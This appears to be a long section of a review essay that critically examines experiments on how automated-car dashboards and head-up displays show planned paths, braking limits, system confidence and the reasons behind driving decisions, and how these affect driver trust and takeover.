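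Because the names and reminders changed together, the experiment can't show which helped. The reminders also nearly gave away the answers to the questions. But a misleading name can do harm before the driver sees any display. In an IIHS survey of more than 2,000 drivers, 48 per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the four other names in the survey, the figure was 33 per cent or lower.

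### The current manoeuvre and the next one

A driver cannot tell why the car has started to move sideways just from knowing that lane centring is on. A BMW manual on ManualsLib (2021) describes an instrument panel animation that shows the lane change while the car carries it out. The animation confirms that the movement is deliberate, but it may come too late for a supervising driver who would have objected to the lane change.

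Another BMW manual, in ManualsLib's *Display in the instrument cluster*, describes an icon for a lane change that the car will need to make. A green tick means the function is active, and a red cross means the system cannot help with this lane change. The cross is useful because a driver who sees only "lane change ahead" may wait for the car to change lanes itself.

The simplest sign of the next manoeuvre is the turn indicator. Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a richer display on a HUD would raise trust. Thirty people, with an average age of 26, sat in a Volkswagen Passat in a garage and watched three seven-minute films of city driving on the wall in front of them. A tablet reflected in a thin acrylic pane served as the HUD. Each person saw three displays, one with each film:

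- The baseline display showed only the car's indicators.
- The miniature world was an animated model of the road and the car, with symbols for turns, nearby objects, traffic lights and dangers.
- The chauffeur was a cartoon driver who reacted to the same events, for example by looking at a traffic light or by glancing sideways and switching on the indicator before a turn.

Participants rated their trust after each film on a scale from 0 to 4. The miniature world averaged 2.9, the chauffeur 2.7 and the indicators 2.4, but these differences were not statistically significant. When participants rated all three displays side by side at the end, the miniature world scored significantly higher than the indicators (p < 0.001) and the chauffeur (p = 0.024), and the chauffeur scored significantly higher than the indicators (p = 0.039). With the usual correction for three comparisons, which lowers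 the threshold to about 0.017, only the miniature world's advantage over the indicators remains significant. Eighteen of the 30 participants said they would choose the miniature world for their own car.

Side-by-side ratings partly measure which display people like best, and participants could easily guess which one the researchers had put more work into. The miniature world also showed what the car had detected, so we cannot attribute its higher ratings to the information about turns. A human drove the car in all the films, and the driving was no better when the HUD showed the miniature world. The higher ratings therefore show more trust but not better-calibrated trust.

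Some participants felt safer with no display. Others mistook the car's cautious driving for uncertainty, and an indicator arrow cannot correct that mistake.

### Drawing the planned path

An arrow can show that the car will go around a cyclist, but a path also shows how much room it will leave. *The influence of system transparency on trust* (Oliveira, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested path displays in a small driverless pod in Coventry. The 25 participants, all employees of a car manufacturer, each took four rides of about four minutes around an indoor arena. Cardboard figures stood along the route, and two researchers played a pedestrian and a cyclist.

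The baseline screen showed the destination, the arrival time and the progress of the journey. The other three interfaces added a yellow path and highlighted the hazards. The path bent when the pod was going to swerve and ended short of the pedestrian when it was going to stop. One interface drew the path and highlights on an animated bird's-eye view and another on a live camera picture, both on a 14-inch screen below the windscreen. The third was an augmented-reality display, a 42-inch transparent screen in place of the windscreen, which laid the path over the real floor. Software played prepared animations according to the pod's position, and the pod did not detect anyone itself.

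Oliveira and colleagues measured trust on a scale from 12 to 84. The average was 60.4 before the rides, 64.0 after the ride with the animation, 64.9 with the camera picture and 66.0 with the augmented-reality windscreen. Only the windscreen scored significantly higher than the baseline screen (p = 0.017). Its effect size, calculated from the differences within each person's scores, is about 0.51, which is moderate, compared with about 0.21 for the animation and 0.29 for the camera picture.

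This is weaker support for augmented reality than it seems. The windscreen did not score significantly higher for trust than the animation (p = 0.16) or the camera picture (p = 0.46), so the experiment can't show that it was the best of the three. A strict correction for the ten pairwise comparisons of trust scores would lower the threshold to 0.005, and the windscreen's advantage over the baseline would no longer be significant.

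The results for understanding are weaker still. Participants rated statements such as whether the vehicle's behaviour "can be forecast". None of the path displays scored significantly higher on these than the journey screen, although a path should make the vehicle's behaviour easier to predict.

In interviews, participants complained that the path slid off the side of the windscreen in turns, when they would have needed it most. They also said that the graphics did not quite line up with the hazards and that the transparent screen darkened the view. The animation and the camera picture drew their eyes down from the scene outside, and some participants felt motion sick. Several said they would no longer need the path once they trusted the pod.

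*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load. It also cites studies in real vehicles in which displays of the detected situation and the planned path improved the user experience.

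### The same idea in a working robotaxi

Xie, Wang and He (2025) studied this question on public roads in Guangzhou in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort*. Sixteen people who had never been in an automated vehicle each took two rides of about half an hour in a commercial driverless taxi, at least three days apart. A screen on the headrest showed the taxi's planned path, updated in real time, and the road users it had detected. On one ride, a cover hid this information. Half the participants had the covered ride first.

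The path display had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.3) or on how predictable people found the vehicle (p = 0.6). These tests average the ratings from before and after each ride, and people gave the first rating before seeing that ride's display. Ratings also didn't rise significantly more during rides with the display (p = 0.3 for trust and 0.2 for predictability), which is a better test of its effect.

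Riding had a much clearer effect. Ratings of predictability rose by 1.46 points on a seven-point scale between the start and end of a ride, whether or not the path was shown. Trust rose by 0.55 points during the first ride, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.88. After the second ride it was only about 0.04 points higher than after the first.

Xie and colleagues suggest that operators could treat the path display as optional as far as trust is concerned. That is a lot to conclude from 16 people, and they acknowledge that their experiment could reliably detect only large effects. If the path display had the same effect size as the Coventry windscreen, about 0.51, a simple paired test with 16 people would detect it a little less than half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take a little over 30 people. The true effect may also be smaller than 0.51, since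 small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects.

### Why the garage, the arena and the road disagree

Sample size may explain much of the disagreement, but the participants also had different tasks. In the garage and the arena, they had little to do except look at the scene and the display. In the taxi, they watched documentaries and knew that their pay depended on a quiz about the films. The path was at the edge of the screen, and an experimenter reminded them to watch the film if they looked away, so many of them may hardly have seen the path. This is a reasonable test of how taxi passengers behave, but it provides little evidence about a supervisor who is watching the road.

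People could also learn much more about how well the vehicle drove from half an hour of smooth driving in city traffic than from four minutes in a slow pod among cardboard figures. Trust did not rise significantly after the pod ride with the journey screen. In Lee and See's terms, the taxi riders could base their trust on performance, so information about the taxi's plans could add less. A display might matter more on a ride with a sudden swerve or an unexplained stop, but none of the 32 taxi rides went badly.

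The influence of the first ride also affects how to interpret the Coventry results. Each participant rode with all four interfaces in varying order, so only about a quarter used any given interface first, and the rest had already ridden in the pod when they rated it. The rise from 60.4 to 66.0 therefore combines the effects of the windscreen and of growing used to the pod. Only the comparison with the journey screen separates the two.

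To measure the effect of the display alone, a tester could give everyone a practice ride without it. A taxi company interested mainly in new customers would do better to compare only first rides, with different people in each group. The Guangzhou experiment had only eight people per group for that comparison.

### Choosing what to draw

None of these three studies tested whether people could predict the vehicle's next move, or compared a symbol with a path while keeping the rest of the display the same. A designer therefore has to choose between the two partly by reasoning about the manoeuvre.

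A path suits sideways movements, such as a swerve around a cyclist or a merge, but is less useful for changes of speed. On the street of parked vans, the car's path is a straight line whether it continues at 45 km/h or slows to 25, so a plain path would not show the supervisor that the car is slowing, but a downward arrow beside the target speed would. Xie and colleagues point out the same gap in the taxi's display and suggest colouring the path to show acceleration. A symbol at a fixed place also stays on the screen in a turn.

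Whether the display should show the current or the next action depends on the person's role. A passenger may only want to know that a movement is deliberate, and showing the current action is enough for that. A supervisor needs to see the next action in time to stop it, especially in a Level 2 car that may start a lane change without her approval. If a lane-change arrow appears only as the car begins to move over, she has to check the mirror during the lane change. But when the car is already doing something unusual, showing only the next action could leave her wondering about the movement she feels. A car that is slowing and about to change lanes should probably show both actions.

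Designers should set the length of the displayed path in seconds, because a fixed distance gives less warning at higher speeds. Three seconds of path covers about 21 metres at 25 km/h, 38 metres at 45 km/h and 100 metres at 120 km/h. Xie and colleagues note that earlier field experiments on motion sickness used cues such as a light strip that came on one to three seconds before a lane change. That much warning may be enough for a passenger to brace, but someone supervising the vehicle, who has to look up, check the mirror and decide, probably needs longer.

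The vehicle keeps revising its plan as traffic moves, so a path that reaches ten seconds ahead will often bend or vanish before the car gets there, and a supervisor may mistake each revision for a fault. The designer could draw only the part of the path that the car is unlikely to change, and show a later lane change with a symbol that stays in outline until the car commits to it.

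## Showing how well the vehicle is coping

A path that bends around a cyclist looks the same whether the software detects the cyclist easily or barely, so the operator also needs performance information to judge how closely to supervise. Where engineers know a limit, a display can show how far the vehicle is from it. For example, if a cruise control can brake at no more than 0.28 g (28 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity), its computer can calculate how close the braking required by the traffic ahead is to that limit. Engineers cannot state other limits exactly, such as how much of a pedestrian a parked van has to hide before the software misses her. In these cases, a display can only show an estimate of the software's confidence.

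The usual argument for displaying either the distance to a system's limits or the system's confidence is that drivers cannot remember those limits. Kunze (2019) adds in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* that even the developers may not know all of them. A distance display covers only known limits, while a confidence estimate could also cover unknown ones if it is accurate, which a designer has to check separately.

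### A shape that grows as the braking limit approaches

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed, or a set gap behind a slower car. Its failures are easy to miss because the gap often shrinks gradually and nothing else changes. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visibile*, cite an experiment in which drivers approaching a stationary queue did not intervene because they believed the cruise control would handle it. To make such failures visible, they designed a display that consists of a single yellow shape. Three variables control it:

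- **Time headway** is the gap divided by the driver's own speed. It sets how high the shape sits on the screen, and the shape sinks as the headway shortens. Above 7 seconds, the shape leaves the screen.
- **Inverse time to collision** is the relative speed divided by the gap. It sets the shape's vertical size. The shape would fill the full height of the screen at the moment of impact, and it stays at a minimum height when a collision is more than 20 seconds away.
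- **Relative speed** is the driver's own speed minus that of the car ahead. It sets the shape's width.

The display uses the inverse of time to collision because time to collision is infinite when the two cars travel at the same speed. The inverse is then zero, and rises as the danger increases.

When the driver's car is catching up with the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape is a triangle pointing down. When the car ahead pulls away, the shape becomes a trapezoid. One dashed line near the bottom of the screen marks a headway of 1.5 seconds, and others trace the sides of a triangle. If the shape grows past those sides, the cruise control has reached its braking limit of 0.28 g.

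While the dashed lines show distance from a known limit, the colour gives a rough indication of confidence by showing how well the radar is working. As rain gets heavier, the shape fades from bright yellow to pale yellow and then light grey. If the radar loses the car ahead, the shape freezes, then jumps to its correct position when the radar finds the car again.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is 45 metres behind another at 25 m/s. The headway is 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 seconds, the relative speed is 5 m/s and the time to collision is 45 ÷ 5 = 9 seconds. A small triangle sits on the headway line. The car ahead then brakes at 5 m/s² (about 0.5 g), and the cruise control immediately brakes at its maximum of 2.75 m/s² (0.28 g).

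| Time since the car ahead braked | Gap | Headway (position) | Relative speed (width) | Inverse time to collision (height) | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45.0 m | 1.50 s | 5.0 m/s | 0.11 per s | 0.03 g |
| 1 s | 38.9 m | 1.43 s | 7.3 m/s | 0.19 per s | 0.07 g |
| 2 s | 30.5 m | 1.24 s | 9.5 m/s | 0.31 per s | 0.15 g |
| 3 s | 19.9 m | 0.91 s | 11.8 m/s | 0.59 per s | 0.35 g |

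The last column gives the steady braking that would just avoid a collision if the car ahead stopped slowing at that moment. It equals the square of the relative speed divided by twice the gap. If the car ahead stopped slowing after two seconds, the cruise control could still avoid a collision, but after three seconds the driver would have to brake.

In the first second the headway hardly changes, but the inverse time to collision rises by about two thirds, so a driver who saw only the headway would notice the problem late. The triangle's size is a better guide because, with evenly spaced scales, its area is proportional to the braking needed. Half its width times its height equals the relative speed squared divided by twice the gap, which is the braking needed.

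However, fixed dashed lines can only approximate the 0.28 g limit. At that rate of braking, a car needs about 18 metres to remove a speed difference of 10 m/s and about 73 metres to remove one of 20 m/s. The times to collision at the limit are then 1.8 and 3.6 seconds, so no single line can represent both.

### What the shape changed for 24 drivers

Seppelt and Lee tested the display in a simulator with 24 drivers, half of whom drove without it. The display was on a 7-inch head-down screen on the dashboard, about 11 degrees below the driver's line of sight and 8 degrees to the side, so it was not a HUD.

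Each person took four 20-minute drives. They drove manually in two, and could switch the cruise control on and off as they saw fit in the other two. Each pair had one drive with spells of heavy traffic and one with spells of rain. In traffic, the car ahead braked at 0.75 to 0.91 g for up to a second, far harder than the cruise control could. In rain, the radar lost the car ahead for 0.5 to 5.3 seconds at a time, and the driver's car sped up towards 89 km/h. A driver who never switched the cruise control off would have met 44 failures in one drive, some barely perceptible and others clearly dangerous. Throughout, drivers also listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them aloud.

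| Measure | With the display | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in traffic | 0 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Early interventions in traffic | 9 | 2 | 0.035 |
| Time to answer a question, traffic | 3.22 s | 4.54 s | 0.059 |
| Time to answer a question, rain | 2.86 s | 4.06 s | 0.033 |

The clearest benefit was in braking during traffic. Without the display, drivers took longer to brake as the failures became more severe. With it, they reacted faster, and their reaction times varied little with severity (p = 0.017 for the difference in pattern). They also braked at longer headways (p < 0.001). The collision figures are less conclusive than they appear from the p-value. If each of the five collisions were equally likely to happen in either group, all five would fall in the same group one time in 16 (p = 0.06). If one driver had several of the collisions, the evidence is even weaker.

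Seppelt and Lee also conclude that the display led to more appropriate reliance in traffic, but their evidence for this is weaker. Outside the failures, drivers had the cruise control on about two thirds of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. The conclusion depends largely on how drivers took over. Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 interventions into eight clusters, one of which consisted mostly of interventions made in traffic before the hardest braking. Drivers with the display made nine of the 11 interventions in this cluster. Across all eight clusters, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.61), nor did they differ significantly in the proportion of interventions that were safe (p = 0.17).

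Drivers also used the cruise control less in the second half of each spell of rain or traffic than in the first, although the failures were equally severe in both halves. This is the same lag that Lee and Moray found.

In rain, the display had no significant effect on how drivers responded to failures. Most drivers switched the cruise control off, which left only 46 brake responses to analyse. The fading colour also seems to have been a poor choice, because it made the shape harder to see just when drivers needed to notice that it had frozen. Seppelt and Lee suggest making the shape coarser instead of paler.

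The faster answers to the restaurant questions matter because critics expect such displays to increase workload. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the faster answers were not simply careless. The display apparently left drivers with more attention to spare, at least for a task that required listening rather than looking.

Part of the benefit may have had little to do with understanding the automation. Drivers were told to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and earned up to five dollars for doing so, and the display had a line at exactly that headway. Nobody explained the lines, but the drivers had 80 minutes to work them out. The display also made headways more consistent in manual driving, when there was no cruise control to understand, so it may have helped partly by giving drivers a better view of the car ahead. An experiment could separate these effects by showing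 one group the moving shape without the lines that mark the braking limit.

### Constant information or a warning at the limit

The main alternative is display by exception, in which the system shows nothing until it fails and needs immediate attention. Its supporters argue that constant information about a system that usually works will distract people from the road. A warning interrupts drivers only when they need to act, and a loud tone can alert a driver who is looking elsewhere. It also needs no interpretation, whereas a driver has to learn what a growing triangle means.

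Seppelt and Lee argue that a driver who hears only warnings never sees how the system behaves as it approaches a limit. A driver who can watch the displayed shape hundreds of times in ordinary driving may learn which situations the system handles easily and which take it close to its limit. The driver can then step in early, or switch the system off before joining dense traffic.

Warnings can also come too late. In the worked example, the braking needed passes the 0.28 g limit about 2.7 seconds after the car ahead begins to brake. If the car ahead keeps braking and the driver does nothing, the cars collide about 1.7 seconds later. A driver who takes one second to react to a warning at the limit would have to brake at about 1.4 g, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. A driver who saw the triangle growing and braked two seconds after the car ahead began to brake would need less than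 0.6 g.

A designer could make the warning sound earlier, but then it would also often sound when the car ahead soon stops slowing and the cruise control copes. Drivers tend to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. A continuous display has no threshold, so the designer doesn't have to choose when it should warn. Instead, the driver has to decide when the shape has grown too large, and she can only do that if she is looking at it.

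The 2006 experiment compared the display with no display, so it could not show whether continuous information works better than discrete warnings. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) compared the two, using 48 drivers in a simulator. Drivers with continuous information relied on the cruise control more appropriately, acted more often before a failure became critical and understood the system better. In a second experiment, Seppelt and Lee compared a visual display, an auditory display and a combination of both, and the combination performed best. Sound is useful to a HUD designer because it can provide continuous information without covering any of the road.

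These results fit Manser and colleagues' earlier finding that a flashing icon and a beep at each limitation made no detectable difference to drivers' understanding. But a continuous display usually contains more than performance information. In her dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, Seppelt (2009) describes her display as providing purpose, process and performance information together. The gain in understanding may therefore come partly from seeing what the cruise control is responding to.

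The two approaches also suit different people. A Level 2 supervisor can notice a shape changing near her line of sight. A Level 3 user who is watching a film could miss even a large triangle on the windscreen, so she needs a takeover request. Seppelt and Lee recommend that displays inform drivers "rather than simply alert" them, which allows both approaches. It would be sensible to combine continuous information for attentive drivers with a warning for those who aren't paying attention.

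### Telling the driver that the car is unsure

A car can calculate how far it is from a braking limit by measuring speeds and gaps. Confidence is harder to display because the software can be uncertain about several things at once. On the street of parked vans, it may be uncertain whether the shape between them is a person, whether that person will step out, or where the lane edge is. Most experimental displays have reduced all this to a single overall confidence level.

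*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller et al., 2013) used a simulator experiment to compare drivers who saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain with drivers who did not. Every driver experienced both high and low reliability while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision. The data also suggested that they were more aware of the situation and better understood that the automation could fail. They trusted the automation more and found it more acceptable.

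Helldin and colleagues published a conflicting result in the same year, from a study that showed confidence as a row of seven bars in the instrument panel. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, drivers who saw the bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Peintner and colleagues in which showing uncertainty as either bars or percentages also lowered trust.

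In his thesis, Kunze tested a human-like symbol in the instrument panel that changed with the system's uncertainty. It improved trust calibration and situation awareness, but drivers kept glancing at it and reported more effort. He then built a display that drivers could take in without looking at it directly. In a second simulator study, they made fewer monitoring glances and reported less effort than with the symbol, while the benefits for trust and driving remained. A display that reduces trust in an unreliable system may therefore still need redesigning if checking it takes too much of the driver's attention.

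Separate confidence levels for separate functions, such as steering and braking, would tell the driver more. Kunze found that this extra detail can raise workload, so he developed an augmented-reality concept to limit the increase. To choose its graphics, he asked people to sort visual features from low to high uncertainty. They ordered changes of hue and animated effects consistently and rated them highly. This shows that people agree on which colour or movement means "less sure", but not that such a display would help them take over better.

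Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Trustworthy Automation*, reached the least favourable result for confidence displays. Ten people watched videos in a simulator while the car drove itself. After three to five minutes, a five-second countdown began, and the driver then had to take over. Each person used five interfaces:

- a baseline with the speed, the countdown and an indication of who was in control;
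- the baseline with a smiling, neutral or frowning face that showed the car's confidence;
- the baseline with a general hazard sign placed roughly where the problem was;
- the baseline with a specific sign, such as one for roadworks or an unpredictable vehicle;
- the baseline with both the face and the specific sign.

The specific sign worked best overall. Drivers who saw it were quickest to find the reason for the takeover, and they kept closest to an expert driver's path when there was no hazard or a stationary one. The face did worst with moving hazards, where drivers who had seen it used the brake and accelerator more heavily after taking over. Rezvani and colleagues conclude that showing the car's uncertainty harmed the experience and the driving, while showing its awareness of the hazard helped.

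That conclusion is stronger than their results allow. The face came fourth in their overall ranking and the baseline came last, so whether the face appears harmful depends on the measure used. They give no p-values for these comparisons, and with ten people the differences could easily be due to chance. In the terms used for windscreen displays, they were also comparing performance information with process information, because a roadworks sign shows what the car has detected. The finding therefore supports hazard signs more strongly than it counts against confidence displays.

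### Why trust rose in one experiment and fell in another

Separating trust from behaviour resolves some of the conflict. Drivers with Beller's symbol had more time before a collision, and drivers with Helldin's bars took over sooner. Both displays apparently helped people respond, although trust rose with one and fell with the other. Drivers with the bars also spent more time on other tasks. Taking over sooner while doing more of other tasks makes sense if the bars showed drivers when they could safely look away and when they could not.

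Lower trust may also have been appropriate, as it probably was in the experiment by Manser and colleagues. An accurate display should reduce trust that is too high and increase trust that is too low, and averaging trust across good and bad conditions can hide both changes.

The form of the display is another possible cause, though a friendly appearance can't be the whole explanation. Beller's symbol was human-like, while the bars and percentages were abstract, and people may accept a sign of uncertainty more readily when it has a face. But Rezvani's display also used a face and made people uneasy, and Kunze's human-like symbol required extra glances and effort.

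Jansen and colleagues suggest that the bars lowered trust because they didn't show the reason for the uncertainty. A driver who sees four bars out of seven doesn't know whether to look for a pedestrian, a faded lane line or nothing in particular. This explanation fits Rezvani's results well, since the specific hazard sign showed people where to look, and most people still reported high trust when it appeared with the face. But it doesn't fit Beller's result well, because trust rose even though the simple uncertainty symbol didn't show the reason either.

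The decision facing the driver may matter more than the display's appearance. In Beller's experiment, drivers had to cooperate with an automated system that could fail, so a sign of doubt gave them a reason to prepare. In Rezvani's, drivers already knew from the countdown that they would be driving in five seconds. A frown could not help them decide whether to take over, and it used up some of the time they had to find the hazard. If so, a confidence display is useful when the operator has to choose how closely to watch or whether to intervene, and much less useful once the car has made that choice. This seems the most plausible explanation, but it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and none of them varied the symbol, the stated reason or the driver's decision alone.

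Nearly all of this evidence also comes from dashboard displays. A HUD could make checking easier, but it could also make an unnecessary worry harder to ignore. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) examined three HUD designs for showing uncertainty to Level 3 users who were doing another task on the same HUD. The designs were meant to draw users' gaze back to the road. Heatmaps can show whether this happened, but not whether users understood what the uncertainty was about.

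### Showing the mistakes themselves

A car can show what it has detected, instead of summarising its uncertainty in a symbol, and let people see where it goes wrong. Jansen and colleagues tried this with 50 people, who watched films of real drives twice a day for three days. Software coloured vehicles blue, people and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow. Icons above pedestrians showed whether the software predicted that they would cross or stay on the pavement, or was uncertain. The researchers left the errors in, so an outline might not fit its object, or the software might mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian or predict the wrong behaviour.

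Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days and were higher in the evening than in the morning. The rise may be due more to familiarity than to the display, as seems to have been the case in the Guangzhou taxi. The viewers had mixed reactions to inconsistent detections and predictions. They asked to see the car's intended path and to have a way to intervene.

Unlike bars, visible errors show where the problem is. If the red outline around the half-hidden pedestrian keeps disappearing, the supervisor knows which gap to watch. But she can judge an error only if she can see the real object herself, and she may mistake a harmless flicker in the graphics for a fault in the driving. Higher trust is also an odd goal for a display of mistakes. Jansen and colleagues studied Level 4 and 5 vehicles, where more trust may be useful to passengers if the vehicle deserves it. For a Level 2 supervisor,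 the same rise could mean she has grown used to the errors and stopped reacting to them.

A similar problem affects letting a computer design the display. In the three-day online study of 2026 mentioned above, 74 people viewed visualisations on a simulated windscreen. For some of them, an optimising program adjusted 16 settings, such as the size and transparency of the graphics, in response to their ratings. Its targets included higher trust, perceived safety and acceptance, and lower cognitive load. Ratings improved over the three days in the groups that kept using the program. The settings did not include an explicit gauge of the car's confidence. If they had, the program would have been rewarded for fading out the gauge whenever it correctly made people trust the car less. A designer who wants to use this method for supervisors would need to give the program a different target, such as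 how often supervisors correctly intervene or correctly leave the car alone.

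## Showing how the vehicle reached its decision

On the street of parked vans, a falling confidence gauge gives the supervisor a reason to pay attention. Process information can also show her where to look and why the car is slowing, which the gauge doesn't. Its three layers are detection, prediction and the reason for the manoeuvre. A display that shows only what the car detected can seem to explain the decision as well, because people infer the reason themselves.

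### Detection, prediction and reason

*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual structure of an automated car's software. The software first finds objects in the data from cameras, radar and other sensors, then predicts what they will do, and then plans the car's manoeuvre. A display can show the output of each stage, but the last stage produces a path, which is purpose information. To explain why the car chose that path, the designer has to find a way to show how it is linked to whatever made it necessary.

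| Layer | The half-hidden pedestrian | Typical drawing | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | There is a person between the vans | An outline or coloured shape over the person | "Pedestrian" |
| Prediction | She may step out | A symbol above her head | "May cross" |
| Reason | The car is slowing so that it can stop if she does | A highlight on her alone, with a line on the road where the car would stop | "Slowing for pedestrian" |

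If a dozen people are on the pavement and the display outlines them all, the supervisor can see that the car has detected them but not which one it is slowing for. Outlining only the person between two vans suggests why the car is slowing.

Some reasons for a vehicle's decision can't be outlined on the display because they aren't objects. In one scenario from *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, an automated car stops at a green light, creeps forward, and turns left about ten seconds later, after an oncoming car has passed. Outlining the oncoming car would help, but the full reason is that the oncoming car has priority. The display needs a symbol or a few words to show that traffic rule.

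Predictions are the hardest layer to draw because they concern something that hasn't happened. Colley and colleagues drew a circle above each pedestrian's head, coloured dark blue if the software predicted the person would cross, light blue if it predicted they would stay on the pavement, and yellow if it could not determine which. For vehicles, they drew a row of arrows along the predicted path, shading from blue where the prediction was more certain to pink where it was less certain. Viewers have to learn these codes, whereas an outline around a person needs little explanation.

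### Spoken messages about the action and its cause

A much-cited experiment on explaining a car's actions used a voice and no screen. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, asked 64 university students to drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically when debris or a jaywalking pedestrian suddenly appeared. A voice announced the braking about a second in advance. There were four groups:

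- One heard "Car is braking", which the researchers call a how message.
- One heard "Obstacle ahead", a why message.
- One heard both, as "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".
- One heard nothing.

The how message is purpose information, and only the why message is process information.

Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the full sentence, a large difference (d of about 1.3). But among drivers who did not hear that the car was braking, adding the reason made no difference. The reason therefore seems to have prevented the harm done by the bare announcement, but there is little sign that hearing the reason alone was better than hearing nothing. The paper's abstract gives a more favourable account, crediting why messages with better driving.

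Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on running over the road edge. The p-value for that effect is about 0.01, above the 0.008 threshold that a strict correction for six measures would set, so the result is suggestive but not settled.

The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. Wondering why the car was braking may also have distracted them. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers measured neither. They also never asked drivers what had happened or why, although the paper's subtitle includes the words "driver understanding".

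Giving a reason improved drivers' opinion of the car. They rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described it, and the total was 24.3 out of 40 with a reason and 21.4 without one (p < 0.05). The researchers treat this as a measure of trust, although a driver could find a car dominant without trusting it.

Drivers also rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt. Koo and colleagues report that the full sentence produced the worst feelings and the reason alone the best. But the full sentence also went with the safest driving, so they recommend giving both parts when safety is at stake and the reason alone otherwise.

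However, the evidence for the unpleasant feelings is inconsistent. The paper states that higher scores mean more positive feelings, yet the group it describes as least positive has the higher average, 15.6 against 11.8. The simplest explanation is that the printed averages are for negative feelings. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.001, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.02.

### What carries over from a voice to a windscreen

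A visual display that announces the car's action may also need to show the reason for it. A driver can already feel the car braking, so "Car is braking" adds little, while "Obstacle ahead" may be new information. This should apply to symbols as much as to speech, so a downward arrow beside the target speed should work better with a pedestrian symbol next to it.

The drawback of giving both parts may not apply to a HUD. Koo and colleagues think that the full spoken sentence overloaded drivers, who had to take in the state of the car and the state of the road together. Speech also presents the parts in order, and their sentence gave the cause last. A HUD can show the arrow and the pedestrian symbol at the same moment, and the supervisor can look at either one first. However, the supervisor has to look at the HUD to get the message, but could hear a spoken one while looking elsewhere.

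A windscreen display can also show where the cause of a decision is. The message "Obstacle ahead" is adequate for debris in the lane, but it would poorly describe a pedestrian standing to one side between two vans. An outline around the pedestrian shows both what the vehicle is responding to and where it is. The experiment found fewer road-edge errors, but it included no visual messages, so we cannot assume the same result for any of these designs.

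### A windscreen that explains the street

Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018), in *Catch My Drift*, built a much richer visual explanation in Munich and tested it with factual questions. They first surveyed 51 people about what such a display should contain. The least popular idea was a drawing of the area that the car's sensors cover. More than two thirds wanted highlighted hazards, explanations of the car's behaviour and its imminent path. The finished display therefore marked the objects and rules that mattered to the car's decisions, and left out how the sensors worked:

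- **Detection:** Yellow outlines marked possible threats and red outlines marked direct threats in the car's path. At junctions, red arrows on the road showed the direction of approaching traffic, with up to three arrowheads to indicate distance.
- **Behaviour of others:** A cube rotated above a moving vehicle that affected the car's decision. Red meant that it was driving dangerously, for example by ignoring the right of way, yellow that it was behaving unusually, and green that it was safe.
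- **Reason:** Enlarged road signs lay on the road surface at junctions, and a panel showed whether the car had priority or would yield. Another panel could show that the car was going slowly because of potential hazards.
- **Purpose and performance:** Indicators announced acceleration and braking, a bar on the road marked where the car would stop in an emergency, and a gauge showed the automation's confidence.

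Thirty-two people with an average age of 27 sat in a simulator that projected a city around them. The car drove itself for about three minutes on each of four routes, and the participants had no other task. Each person saw the full display on two routes and only speed, trip and navigation information on the other two. One route of each pair was in clear weather and the other in fog that cut visibility to about 50 metres. The hazards included children running into the road, cars jumping red lights and a car pulling out late from a parking space.

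The researchers used SAGAT-style freeze probes, but at set moments rather than random ones. They asked participants questions such as how many pedestrians were present, why the car had just slowed sharply and what it would do next. After each route, participants also rated their own awareness and their trust.

| Measure | Basic display | Full display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, clear | 50% | 70% | 0.74 |
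| Probe score, fog | 39% | 65% | 1.13 |
| Self-rated awareness (1–19), clear | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.59 |
| Self-rated awareness (1–19), fog | 8.3 | 13.4 | 1.49 |
| Trust (1–7), clear | 4.6 | 5.5 | 0.66 |
| Trust (1–7), fog | 4.1 | 5.4 | 0.95 |

All six differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.002). The gain in probe scores was medium in clear weather and large in fog, and people scored higher in fog with the full display than in clear weather without it. Lindemann and colleagues had also expected the display to limit how much fog reduces awareness. Fog lowered probe scores by 5 percentage points with the full display and 10 without it, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.42).

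This is strong evidence that the display as a whole helped people answer questions about the scene, but weaker evidence that they understood the car's decisions. About half of the questions concerned perception and only a quarter comprehension. The researchers had too few questions of each type to analyse them separately, so most of the gain could have come from people noticing more.

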